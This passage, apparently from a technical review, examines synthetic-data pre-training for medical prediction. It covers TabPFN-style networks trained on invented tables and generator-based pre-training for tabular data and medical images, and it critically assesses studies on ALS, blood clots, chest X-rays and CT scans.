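Two studies tested synthetic pre-training followed by fine-tuning on small tables. Longato, Tavazzi and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks and Transfer Learning*, predicted three-year mortality in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a rare and fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. They started with 985 patients from a register in north-western Italy. After excluding those with too few visits or an unknown outcome, they had 399 for training, 98 for validation and 129 for testing. They counted a tracheostomy as a death, as ALS trials usually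 do.

Their generator was a dynamic Bayesian network, in which arrows connect variables at one visit to variables at the next. They fitted it to the training patients, then simulated 100 possible courses of the disease for each real patient, starting from that patient's first visit. This produced about 39,900 virtual patients for training and 9,800 for validation.

They pre-trained a recurrent network, which reads a patient's visits in order, on these virtual patients. They then replaced its output unit with several new layers and trained only the new layers on the real patients for 20 rounds. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole network with a learning rate 100 times smaller.

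On the 129 test patients, the fine-tuned network had an AUC of 0.702, compared with 0.649 for a network trained only on real data. The researchers gave no confidence interval. About 99 of the test patients died within three years and 30 survived, so a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for the fine-tuned network. Comparing both networks on the same patients would be more precise than comparing separate intervals, but it would require each network's prediction for every patient. The observed gain of 0.053 is promising, but the true gain could be much smaller or zero.

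Some of the benefit may come from medical knowledge. Longato and colleagues restricted the arrows in the Bayesian network that generated their synthetic data. For example, they required disability scores to depend on the time since the disease began and prevented clinical measurements from influencing a patient's sex. These rules came from outside the dataset, and the neural network trained only on real data did not have them. They also did not report results for a simple survival model or for the Bayesian network itself, which could have predicted mortality directly.

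In *Assessing VTE Risk in Cancer Patients Using Deep Learning Synthetic Data Generation*, Bech, Lobato and colleagues (2023) predicted which cancer patients would develop a blood clot in a vein within six months. They used 361 patients and four features: tumour type, tumour stage, whether body mass index was above 25, and a genetic risk score. They generated 150,000 artificial patients with a copula GAN, which first transforms each numerical feature to a normal distribution. They then pre-trained a network on these artificial patients and fine-tuned it on the real ones in five-fold cross-validation.

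The baseline was ONCOTHROMB, a published logistic regression score that uses the same features. The thesis on this work, *Assessing VTE Risk in Cancer Patients using Deep Learning Synthetic Data Generation* (Bech, 2023), describes reproducing the score as a benchmark. Because there were only four features, some patients had identical records, so the researchers reported results with and without duplicates.

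| AUC | ONCOTHROMB | Network, synthetic data only | Network, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without duplicates | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| With duplicates | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The network trained only on synthetic data matched the score, and fine-tuning it on real patient data improved the result. *Synthetic Data Supports Cancer Survival Model Transfer* describes a Korean colorectal cancer study in which fine-tuning on real patient data also improved results.

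The improvement could matter to doctors because the fine-tuned network flagged fewer patients unnecessarily over much of the range of sensitivities. At 80% sensitivity, only about 30% of the patients ONCOTHROMB flags develop a clot, so the other 70% would take anticoagulants unnecessarily and risk bleeding.

Bech and colleagues fitted their generator to all 361 patients before dividing them into folds. The synthetic data therefore reflected the features and outcomes of the patients later used for testing, which could have raised the network's AUC. They also did not report results for a network trained only on real data, so the gain could come from using a neural network instead of logistic regression. They gave no confidence interval and said they were collecting new data for further validation.

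### When synthetic data helped

Gains were largest in very small samples, but the sample size at which they disappeared depended on the data. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, synthetic records clearly helped with up to about 650 real records for insurance claims and up to about 3,000 for drug side-effect reports. The side-effect data has categorical variables with many possible values, so even a sample of 1,000 records leaves out many combinations. Wang and Shen's sample of 433 people was also small relative to its 171 features.

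The gains also depended on the type of model. Flexible models that learned from scratch, such as boosted trees and neural networks, gained the most. Ridge logistic regression gained at most 0.002 in Wang and Shen's tests, probably because its simple form and penalty already limited overfitting. TabPFN gained little because its own pre-training had already given it a prior.

A weak baseline also made synthetic data look more useful. In the study by Huet-Dastarac and colleagues, switching from boosted trees to TabPFN without using synthetic data would have raised the AUC by about 0.10 with 50 records and 0.02 with 350. Both gains are larger than those from adding synthetic records to boosted trees. Wang and Shen, Longato and colleagues, and Bech and colleagues did not compare their networks with TabPFN, so it is unclear whether synthetic data would have given those networks any advantage over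 TabPFN.

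## Networks pre-trained on invented prediction tasks

TabPFN's advantage over boosted trees in very small samples comes from pre-training on artificial data that has no connection to the hospital's patients.

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network (PFN), a type of network that Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. Developers train it once on a very large number of invented tables, each with its own relation between features and outcome. A hospital then gives the trained network its records and a new patient's features, and the network outputs a probability for each possible outcome without changing its weights.

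### One training step

A program invents the tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the company that develops TabPFN, describes the procedure for the newest version:

1. Choose the number of rows and features at random.
2. Draw a random causal graph, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no loops.
3. Give each variable a random function that calculates it from its causes, and add some noise.
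4. For each row, fill in the variables that have no causes, then follow the arrows to calculate the rest.
5. Pick some variables as features and one as the outcome, and process the finished table.

For example, among four variables with no medical meaning, A might cause B and C, which together cause D. The program could draw A at random, set B to 2A plus noise and C to A² plus noise, and let D equal B when C is above 1 and −B otherwise. It might then keep B and C as features, label the outcome "yes" when D is above its median, and leave A out as an unmeasured cause.

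Suppose the table has 120 rows. The network receives 100 of them with their outcomes and 20 without. It predicts the 20 hidden outcomes, the training program compares these predictions with the true values, and gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly. The next step uses new tables from new graphs, so the network can improve only by getting better at inferring a relation from the rows it receives, not by memorising old tables.

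Most PFNs are transformers, in which each row's internal representation is computed using those of other rows. Müller and colleagues left out information about row order, so shuffling the patients does not change the prediction.

### Why the best prediction is the Bayesian one

The training loss is

L(θ) = E[ −log q_θ(y | x, D) ]

where D is the set of rows with known outcomes, x is the features of another row, y is its hidden outcome and q_θ is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to that outcome. The expectation E is an average over all the tables the program could invent.

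The same D and x can come from many different causal graphs, some of which lead to "yes" and others to "no". Let p(y | x, D) be the share of these cases with outcome y. Müller and colleagues show that the loss is the average cross-entropy between p and q, which splits into two parts:

L(θ) = E[ H(p(· | x, D)) ] + E[ KL( p(· | x, D), q_θ(· | x, D) ) ]

The first part, the entropy H, is the uncertainty that remains even with the best possible prediction, and it does not depend on the weights. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly p(y | x, D).

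For example, if 30% of the cases with a given D and x have the outcome, predicting 30% gives an average loss of 0.611. Predicting 50% gives 0.693, and predicting 10% gives 0.765.

This p is also the Bayesian posterior prediction:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) · p(t | D) dt

Here t is one possible causal model, and its weight p(t | D) depends on how often the program draws it and how well it fits the records in D. The integral is usually too hard to calculate, but the network learns to approximate it from examples.

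Trained networks can come very close to this ideal. Müller and colleagues tested theirs on Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth functions for which the exact answer is known, and its predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. For a prior too complex to give an exact answer, the network was more accurate than two standard approximations and more than 200 times faster. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar check with priors over two, five or ten possible distributions. The network's distance from the exact Bayes estimator was small compared with the estimator's own excess error.

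### What the guarantee covers

For the hospital with 2 complications in 20 operations, a PFN's ideal prediction depends on the invented hospitals used to train it. If their complication rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the ideal prediction for the next operation is (2 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 13.6%. If the rates follow a Beta(2, 48) distribution, with an average of 4%, it is (2 + 2) / (20 + 50) = 5.7%, the same as the earlier estimate with 50 imaginary patients.

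Each network would have the lowest possible loss on its own invented hospitals, but no one can tell from the mathematics which network is right for the real hospital.

An ideal network, which real ones only approximate, is guaranteed to have the lowest average loss over the invented tables of any way of turning D and x into probabilities. This guarantee does not cover any particular hospital, and it covers the average over real hospitals only if their data resembles the invented tables. The same limits apply to calibration. Among invented patients with a predicted risk of 20%, one in five will have the outcome, but the share among real patients may be different.

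More data does not always correct a poor prior. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) shows that, under certain conditions, if the program could never draw the true relation, the exact Bayesian prediction settles on the closest relation that the program can draw. That relation may be good enough if the program draws a wide enough range of relations.

A trained network may not do even that for tables larger than those in its training. Nagler therefore analyses its error directly, as variance plus bias. The variance disappears as the number of patients n grows, if the effect of changing one patient's record shrinks faster than 1/√n. The bias disappears only if the prediction for a new patient relies increasingly on similar patients, which the transformer design does not ensure. In practice, the first TabPFN kept improving beyond the roughly 1,000 rows it had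 trained on, but Nagler could reduce its bias further by making its predictions rely more on similar rows.

### Compared with a distribution fitted to the patients

TUTOR draws its artificial patients from a distribution fitted to the hospital's real patients, so they add no information about the population. A PFN's invented tables instead reflect its developers' assumptions about how tables in general arise. These assumptions may be wrong, but they don't depend on the hospital's data, so each real patient is counted as evidence only once, as in a standard Bayesian analysis.

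The difference matters for chance patterns. TUTOR's random forest could learn such a pattern as a rule, as with the four young influenza patients. An ideal PFN would account for how often four matching outcomes arise by chance in its invented tables, and would normally give the next such patient a probability below 100% of the same outcome.

But a PFN's prior isn't medical knowledge. A PFN that receives only numbers treats fever like any other column and has to learn from the hospital's patients whether fever raises or lowers the risk of influenza.

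Double counting can still occur if the hospital adds copies of patients' records or synthetic patients to the network's input. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues got better calibration by adding copies. This would not be expected if the real datasets closely resembled the tables in TabPFN's pre-training, so it may be a sign of a mismatch between them.

Developers can also tune the invented tables to real data. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the team trained about 100 networks with different settings, including settings for the invented data, and compared them on validation datasets. It then used the previous TabPFN to predict which of 10,000 other settings would work well. This tuning could inflate results on public medical datasets if those datasets or similar ones helped to select the settings, but it does not use a hospital's private records twice.

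A fitted generator can reproduce the peculiarities of a small sample, while a PFN can do badly on relationships that were rare or absent in the invented tables it was trained on. TabPFN-2.5, for instance, had trouble with rapidly oscillating functions. Prior Labs fixed this in TabPFN-3 by including more of these functions in its training.

Neither method can detect from the development cohort alone that the target population is different. In most invented tables, the rows with known outcomes and the rows with hidden outcomes come from the same causal model. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on some tasks in which the two groups of rows differ, but these cover only the kinds of shift that the developers thought of.

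### From TabPFN to its latest rivals

The first TabPFN could handle only small, clean tables of numbers. The second version added support for categories, missing values and outliers, and later versions mainly allowed larger tables. The table gives the recommended limits and the number of weights in the classification networks.

| Version | Released | Rows | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
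| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 (up to 200 features) | 20,000 (up to 1,000 rows) | 53 million |

Developers usually compare these networks on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets from many fields. TabPFN-2.5 matched AutoGluon 1.4, a combination of many models that had four hours of tuning on each dataset. A variant with further training on 43 real datasets did better, so pre-training on invented tables alone had left room for improvement. TabPFN-3 beat tuned combinations of boosted trees in at least 80% of comparisons.

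Two models have since scored higher than TabPFN-3. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, describe a Google network with about 400 million weights, also trained only on invented causal tables. They ranked models by Elo rating, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. On TabArena's 38 classification datasets, TabFM scored 1,769, EXAONE-Tabular 1,768 and TabPFN-3 1,642. On the usual Elo scale, TabFM would be expected to beat TabPFN-3 in about two out of three comparisons. Its typical error was about 9% lower than TabPFN-3's.

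A version of TabFM that uses a language model to design extra features for each dataset scored 1,941. That score depends partly on the language model's broad training on data other than the invented tables.

TabPFN has been used in medicine more than in any other field, with more than 50 published medical uses by November 2025. But TabArena does not show how large TabPFN's advantage would be for a hospital with 100 patients.

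### How much the choice of invented tasks matters

TabPFN's designers changed both the network and the invented tables between versions, so the improvement can't show how much the tables contributed. In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) varied only the tables. They trained the same small network, with the same settings, on 40,000 tables from each of 12 priors and tested it on 21 datasets from TabArena and 31 from OpenML-CC18. The table shows the average AUC for some of these priors.

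| Invented tables | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Original TabPFN program: random neural networks | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL v1: decision trees added | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICL v2: more varied graphs and features | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Five families of functions | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Several families mixed within each table | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| Five families, plus missing values, outliers and noisy labels | 0.832 | 0.813 |
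| Five families, plus distribution shifts | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| Everything combined, from easy to hard | 0.819 | 0.825 |

Changing only the pre-training tables raised the AUC from near chance to above 0.8. Mixing different kinds of functions within a table, such as decision trees and smooth curves, produced the largest gain over the five basic families. Messy data also helped, but combining all the variations did not give the best result. Bouadi and colleagues think 40,000 tables were too few for the network to learn from so much variety.

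The low scores for the original program do not mean that TabPFN itself performed that badly, because its full training used far more tables. The experiment partly measures how quickly a small network can learn from each prior. With more training, the differences between priors might shrink or their ranking might change. The benefit of training on distribution shifts may also be larger than the table shows, since the benchmarks were not designed to test for shifts.

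Bouadi and colleagues also compared the invented tables with four real datasets, one of them on diabetes. The tables from their full program had more realistic correlations between features than those from TabICL v2, but less realistic distributions of individual features. The network trained on the full program's tables still did better. This suggests that realistic correlations matter more than realistic distributions, although it is only one comparison between two programs.

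### Tables with thousands of features

Genetic and molecular studies often measure thousands of features in a few hundred patients. If none of 20,000 features were related to the disease, about 1,000 would still pass the usual 5% significance test. A network trained only on tables with up to a few hundred features has had little training in ignoring so many chance associations.

In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) continued training TabPFN v2 on invented tables with as many as 8,000 features. They first generated tables with 40 to 400 rows and 50 to 350 features, then widened them by adding more features. Most of the new features were weighted sums of a few original ones plus random noise, and new categorical features copied their values from existing ones. This imitates molecular data, in which many measurements are noisy and closely related. The training ran for 10,000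 steps, with 8 or 16 tables in each.

The resulting network could handle more than 30,000 features. It matched or exceeded TabPFN v2's performance and was less affected by noise. Kolberg and colleagues also used its attention scores, which indicate how strongly the network links each feature to the outcome, to find important features. Many of these agreed with earlier biological findings, which makes the method plausible. The unfamiliar features still need testing in other patients because attention scores can be unreliable.

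TabPFN-3 can also process up to 20,000 features directly. Prior Labs tested it on six datasets, mostly biomedical, with 100 to 320 samples and 1,100 to 22,200 features. These datasets cover only a small part of molecular medicine.

### Tests on health records

In *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (April 2026), Pham and colleagues tested TabPFN v2 and related networks on health records from 12 public datasets, two large American intensive-care databases (MIMIC-IV and eICU) and an Irish hospital. The table shows the AUC on some of the tasks. In the last four, the models predicted infections that patients acquired in intensive care.

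| Task | Records | Logistic regression | XGBoost | TabPFN v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 76 | 0.688 | 0.865 | 0.818 |
| Thyroid cancer recurrence | 383 | 0.984 | 0.946 | 0.981 |
| Liver disease | 583 | 0.757 | 0.727 | 0.758 |
| Brain tumour grade | 839 | 0.883 | 0.864 | 0.876 |
| Pneumonia, MIMIC-IV | 24,495 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.783 |
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | 35,885 | 0.886 | 0.914 | 0.905 |
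| Sepsis, eICU | 120,442 | 0.940 | 0.983 | 0.821 |
| Urinary infection, eICU | 124,828 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.641 |

TabPFN beat XGBoost on three of the four small datasets. But on those three, logistic regression was within 0.007 of TabPFN or slightly better. A hospital with a few hundred patients should therefore try logistic regression before assuming it needs a pre-trained network.

Pham and colleagues also trained models on random samples from the two intensive-care databases. With about 1,000 patients, TabPFN and related models performed best. With more than about 10,000, networks trained from scratch matched or outperformed several of them.

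On eICU, TabPFN fell well below even logistic regression. Its result for sepsis also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.133, compared with 0.001 for XGBoost. Several things made these tasks hard for it:

- The data had more than ten times as many rows as TabPFN v2's recommended limit.
- The models received up to 500 features, many of them with little relevance to the outcome.
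- Urinary infections were rare, at about one in 72 stays.

Even a large dataset has few cases to learn from when the outcome is rare. In another test with 10,000 patients, the researchers reduced the number with the outcome to about 20, or one for every 500 patients without it, and all the models performed worse.

Part of the problem was how the networks selected patients to learn from. Some of TabPFN's relatives use only the past patients most similar to the new one, but two patients can have similar records and very different risks. Pham and colleagues trained a small additional network to find patients who were similar in ways that mattered for the outcome. Together with some smaller changes, this raised the AUC of TabDPT, a related network pre-trained on real tables, from 0.961 to 0.990 for sepsis in eICU and from 0.882 to 0.935 for urinary infections. The improved system matched or beat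 XGBoost, but it needed training on the hospital's own data.

The very high scores for sepsis in eICU may be misleading. The features included diagnoses and treatments from the first 12 hours in intensive care, and the definition of sepsis was also based partly on diagnoses and treatments. Some models may therefore have recognised sepsis that doctors had already found.

TabPFN-3 might do better on these databases, since its developers designed it for up to a million rows, but Pham and colleagues did not test it. They trained and tested each model within a single dataset and did not measure calibration.

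They did get near-perfect scores on records from Synthea, a program that simulates patients using explicit rules for how diseases develop. TabPFN's AUC was 1.0 for lung cancer and 0.999 for stroke. But logistic regression also reached 0.993 and 0.992, because a few features were often enough to work out the outcome from the simulator's rules. When every model scores this high, the test can't show which is better. The test also especially favours TabPFN, which was pre-trained to infer the rules behind computer-generated tables. Real patients' outcomes also depend on causes that nobody recorded, and their records contain errors and gaps that a simulator may leave out.

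## Synthetic pre-training for medical images

Developers of medical imaging networks also look for a prior outside the hospital's own data. Some pre-train on images from a generator trained on a large collection of real scans, which brings in information about other patients. Others pre-train on random shapes filled with noise. Like TabPFN's invented tables, these shapes do not resemble real patient data.

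Developers usually start image networks from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, rather than from random weights. Pre-training on synthetic scans is therefore worthwhile only if it gives a better starting point than ImageNet does.

### Generators trained on large collections of scans

ChexGen, a chest X-ray generator, is a clear example of a model that brings in outside information. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained it on 960,000 X-rays with text descriptions from eight public datasets. Like TabSyn, it runs diffusion on compressed data, but it also takes a text description of the X-ray it should produce.

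The text also supplies the label, so the developer does not need a labelling model such as TUTOR's random forest. An X-ray generated from a report of pneumonia is labelled as pneumonia. The label is wrong if the image does not match the text.

Ji and colleagues generated X-rays from the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large dataset from a Boston hospital, and pre-trained a network to recognise the diseases in them. They then fine-tuned it on MedFMC, which was not among the eight datasets, using only a few real X-rays for each of 19 diseases. The table gives the average AUC. In the last two columns, the number of synthetic images was one or five times the size of the real training set.

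| Real examples per disease | ImageNet start | Synthetic start (1×) | Synthetic start (5×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.557 | 0.625 | 0.648 |
| 10 | 0.678 | 0.709 | 0.716 |

This test resembles the situation of a hospital with very few patients, and pre-training helped most when there was the least real data. Even so, an AUC of 0.65 or 0.72 would be too low for most diagnostic uses.

On MIMIC-CXR, a network pre-trained on synthetic X-rays and fine-tuned on 1% of the real ones reached an AUC of 0.786, slightly above the 0.781 of an ImageNet-trained network that used all of them. But ChexGen had trained on MIMIC-CXR and generated the synthetic X-rays from that dataset's reports and labels, so the network had learned indirectly from far more than 1% of the dataset.

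A generator trained on scans from a single other hospital can also help. In *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models for 3D medical image generation*, Khader, Müller-Franzes and colleagues (2023) trained one on 1,844 breast MRI scans from Duke University and generated 2,000 synthetic scans. They pre-trained a network on the synthetic scans without labels, then fine-tuned it to outline the breast in scans from another institution.

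They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the network's outline A and the expert's outline B:

Dice = 2·|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice coefficient is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. With 5% of the 200 labelled scans, or about ten, pre-training raised it from 0.91 to 0.95. Outlining a whole breast is easy, as the score of 0.91 without pre-training shows, so the result may not apply to small tumours.

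Both teams compared synthetic pre-training with ImageNet pre-training or with no pre-training. A harder test would compare it with pre-training directly on the real scans used to train the generator, since the data processing inequality implies that a generator can't add information about patients beyond what is in its training data. The main advantage of synthetic scans may be that a hospital can sometimes share them when it can't share its patients' scans.

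### Random shapes instead of anatomy

RaSD (Randomized Synthesis and Disentanglement) uses no real images in pre-training. Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch in Medical Image Foundation Model Pre-training*, generate each three-dimensional training image in five steps:

1. For each of eight imaginary tissues, draw random noise at several scales and add it together to make a map h.
2. Bend and stretch the maps with a random deformation φ.
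3. Assign every point in the image to the tissue whose map has the highest value there.
4. Give each tissue a random brightness μ between 0 and 1 and a random noise level σ between 0 and 0.1, and fill its regions accordingly.
5. Add uneven brightness, blur and thicker slices, to imitate the defects of real scanners.

For a point p, steps 3 and 4 amount to

tissue(p) = argmax_i h_i(φ(p))

brightness(p) ~ N(μ_tissue(p), σ²_tissue(p)) + background noise

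The computer assigns a tissue to each point, so every image comes with perfect labels. The network learns internal features that are similar for points in the same tissue and different for points in different tissues.

A tissue that is bright in one image may be dark in the next, so the network can't learn a rule such as "bright means bone". It has to separate regions by how they differ within the same image. This should help with real scans, where fluid, for example, is dark on one common type of MRI and bright on another.

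Wei and colleagues pre-trained one network on 1.2 million of these volumes and another on 9.6 million flat images. They then fine-tuned the networks on real data for 56 tasks, covering CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound, retinal images and microscope images of tissue. Some of the datasets were very small. The table shows Dice coefficients for several of these, and the AUC for tuberculosis. The p-values are for the comparison between RaSD and starting from random weights.

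| Task | Images for training / evaluation | Random start | RaSD | Best start from real images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tumours, CT | 15 / 5 | 0.572 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.18 |
| Abdominal organs, CT | 24 / 6 | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.873 | <0.01 |
| Heart, MRI | 15 / 5 | 0.865 | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.16 |
| Liver tumours, MRI | 45 / 15 | 0.588 | 0.676 | 0.675 | <0.01 |
| Retinal blood vessels | 14 / 6 | 0.823 | 0.867 | 0.880 | <0.01 |
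| Tuberculosis, chest X-ray | 117 / 21 | 0.709 | 0.827 | 0.864 | <0.01 |

Wei and colleagues report that RaSD outperformed random initialisation on all 56 tasks. Their tables show one exception, for outlining the optic disc, but that score lies outside its own confidence interval and is probably a misprint. The improvement was statistically significant on 39 tasks. The other tasks often had tiny evaluation sets. For instance, the large gain on liver tumours in CT was measured on five scans.

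On 17 tasks, RaSD performed better than every other network, including those pre-trained on real medical images. It was far behind on some others. Its AUC for grading diabetic eye disease was 0.715, compared with 0.853 for the best network, and its Dice coefficient for outlining lungs in one X-ray dataset was 0.620, compared with 0.846. Random shapes contain no information about what a disease looks like, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't produce rare diseases or unusual anatomy.

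They fine-tuned and tested each network within a single dataset, so they did not check whether it would keep working after a change of scanner. For the CT and MRI tasks, they also seem to have used the same scans to choose when to stop training and to measure performance. This would make all the scores in those tasks somewhat too high.

### Pre-training on 565,000 synthetic chest X-rays

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, compared several ways of using synthetic images and tested the results at other hospitals. They built their image generator, RoentGen-v2, by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, on about 68,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Each X-ray came with text giving the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's conclusions.

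For each report, the researchers requested eight X-rays, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Separate classifiers checked whether each image matched the requested sex, race and age. The researchers retried failed requests up to three times, then discarded the 9.4% of requests that still failed, leaving 565,154 images.

The synthetic images were not filtered by disease. In a separate check, a classifier detected the requested diseases in synthetic images with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.88 for the same diseases in real images. Some synthetic X-rays therefore probably did not show the disease they were labeled with, or showed it less clearly.

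The researchers then trained the same type of network in four ways, using up to 66,000 real X-rays. The table gives the average AUC over eight labels.

| Test data | Real only | Synthetic only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (same hospital) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert (California) | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH (Maryland) | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
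| PadChest (Spain) | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr (Vietnam) | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Pre-training on synthetic images and then fine-tuning on real ones gave the highest AUC on every dataset except CheXpert, where it tied for highest with mixing the two. It raised the AUC over training on real images alone by 0.026 at the home hospital and by 0.032 to 0.065 elsewhere. The network trained only on real X-rays was a fairly strong baseline because it started from ImageNet weights.

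Pre-training may have helped for three reasons, even though the generator and the network learned from almost the same X-rays. The generator had also learned from the radiologists' text, while the network received only 14 yes/no labels per image. Stable Diffusion had learned from a vast number of ordinary pictures. The synthetic set had a different mix of patients, with 40 times as many X-rays of Asian patients as the real training set. Moroianu and colleagues did not test how much each of these contributed. Longer training is a less likely explanation, because they trained every network until its validation results had not improved for 20 rounds.

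After pre-training on synthetic images, a network trained on fewer than 10,000 real X-rays matched the one trained on all 66,000. The generator that made the synthetic images had needed the full collection, so this result does not show that a hospital with only 10,000 X-rays could have done the same on its own.

A dataset of 10,000 images is not small by the standards of most hospitals. Moroianu and colleagues' smallest fine-tuning set had about 3,000 images. By contrast, *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* describes a centre with 181 bone scans. A network trained on those scans had a cross-validated AUC of 0.436, which is no better than guessing.

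A centre like that could not build its own RoentGen-v2, but it could use a published generator or a network already pre-trained on synthetic images. The results on MedFMC suggest that this can help even with one or ten examples per disease. The gain at 66,000 images is weak evidence about the gain at 181, and a generator trained on chest X-rays may not help with bone scans at all.

### Pre-training compared with mixing

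Pre-training outperformed mixing by a much larger margin in a test with very few real images. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained networks to recognise COVID-19 in single slices from chest CT scans. Their generator also started from Stable Diffusion, and it took text giving the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. They used it to make 40,000 slices, 2,000 for each combination of sex, diagnosis and one of five age groups.

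They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. An MCC of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing. The example of 100 patients in the first section has an MCC of 0.66. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated the MCC separately for ten groups, defined by sex and age, then reported the average and the lowest score.

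| Training data | Average MCC | Worst group's MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| Real slices, balanced by diagnosis | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| 40,000 synthetic and 500 real, mixed | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.805 | 0.524 |
| 40,000 synthetic and 40,000 real, mixed | 0.852 | 0.31 |

With almost the same data, pre-training on synthetic slices and then fine-tuning on real ones gave an average MCC 0.109 higher than training on a mix of both, and more than tripled the MCC of the worst group. The mix contained 500 real slices and 40,000 synthetic ones, so the network mostly learned to fit the generator's images, including their errors. Fine-tuning uses only real slices, so the network can correct some of those errors.

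Ibrahim and colleagues gave synthetic slices the same weight as real ones when mixing them. Mixing might have done better if the synthetic slices had counted for less, as in a catalytic prior. Their results show that pre-training beats simple mixing, but it may not beat every way of training on both kinds of data at once. Mixing also worked well when there were as many real slices as synthetic ones.

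The amount of synthetic data that helps may also depend on whether it is mixed with real data or used for pre-training. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the benefit of mixing levelled off at about twice as many synthetic images as real ones, while the benefit of pre-training kept growing up to five times as many. But Moroianu and colleagues found that the benefit of mixing levelled off at about five times as many.

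Ibrahim and colleagues describe their result as a 100-fold saving in real data, because their pre-trained network did better with 585 real slices than another network did with 58,499. But they had trained the generator on another 62,829 real slices, so the pre-trained network depended on more real data in total than the one it beat. They also appear to have used those same 62,829 slices as the test set. If so, the synthetic images could have contained information about the test patients, which would give every network trained on synthetic images an advantage over those trained only on real data. This matters less for the comparison between pre-training and mixing, since both used the same synthetic slices.

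It is also unclear how many patients the 585 slices came from. The training set had about 100 slices per patient, so the 585 could have come from as few as six people or from several hundred. Given this uncertainty, a hospital with data from only six patients should not expect the same result.

### Balanced compared with matched synthetic data

A developer who can choose the age, sex and diagnosis of each synthetic patient also has to decide how common each combination should be. Ibrahim and colleagues compared their balanced set with a matched set of 58,499 synthetic slices, in which each combination was as common as in the real training data.

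After fine-tuning on the same real slices, networks pre-trained on the matched set had an average MCC about 0.12 lower than those pre-trained on the balanced set. This gap remained at every amount of real data from 1% to 100%. The network trained only on real data had an MCC of 0.784; the matched networks stayed below that, and the balanced ones stayed above it.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to the bias in the real data. A matched generator produces few slices for groups with few real patients, so both rounds of training include few examples from those groups. The balanced set had fewer slices than the matched set, so the number of slices can't explain the difference.

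However, unlike the matched set, the balanced set also had equal numbers of healthy and infected patients in every group, so some of the gain may come from balancing the diagnoses rather than age and sex. Balancing the diagnoses in the real data raised the worst group's MCC only from 0.172 to 0.204, but this also meant discarding some real slices. These results come from one generator and one dataset, so they don't yet establish a general rule.

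A balanced set can contain 2,000 synthetic slices for a group with very few real patients, but all of them depend on what the generator learned from those few patients and on assumed similarities between that group and others.

### Training on synthetic images alone

In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether synthetic images could replace a hospital's real training data entirely. They started with ImageNet weights, trained networks only on images from Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, and tested them on real patients. The table compares their AUC with that of networks trained on real medical images.

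| Task and test data | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, RSNA dataset | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia, Chest X-Ray dataset | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Kidney stones, CT | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public dataset | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private cohort | 0.663 | 0.628 |

Pre-training on synthetic images gave slightly worse results for pneumonia and kidney stones, but the differences were not statistically significant. Some of the estimates were too uncertain to show that the two approaches were equally good. For kidney stones, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.600 to 0.823.

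Both networks did well on retinal detachment in the public data but badly in the private cohort. Nano Banana's training data may have included public medical images, a risk that Peng and colleagues mention. But the performance of the network trained on real images fell by about as much, so the cohorts probably differed.

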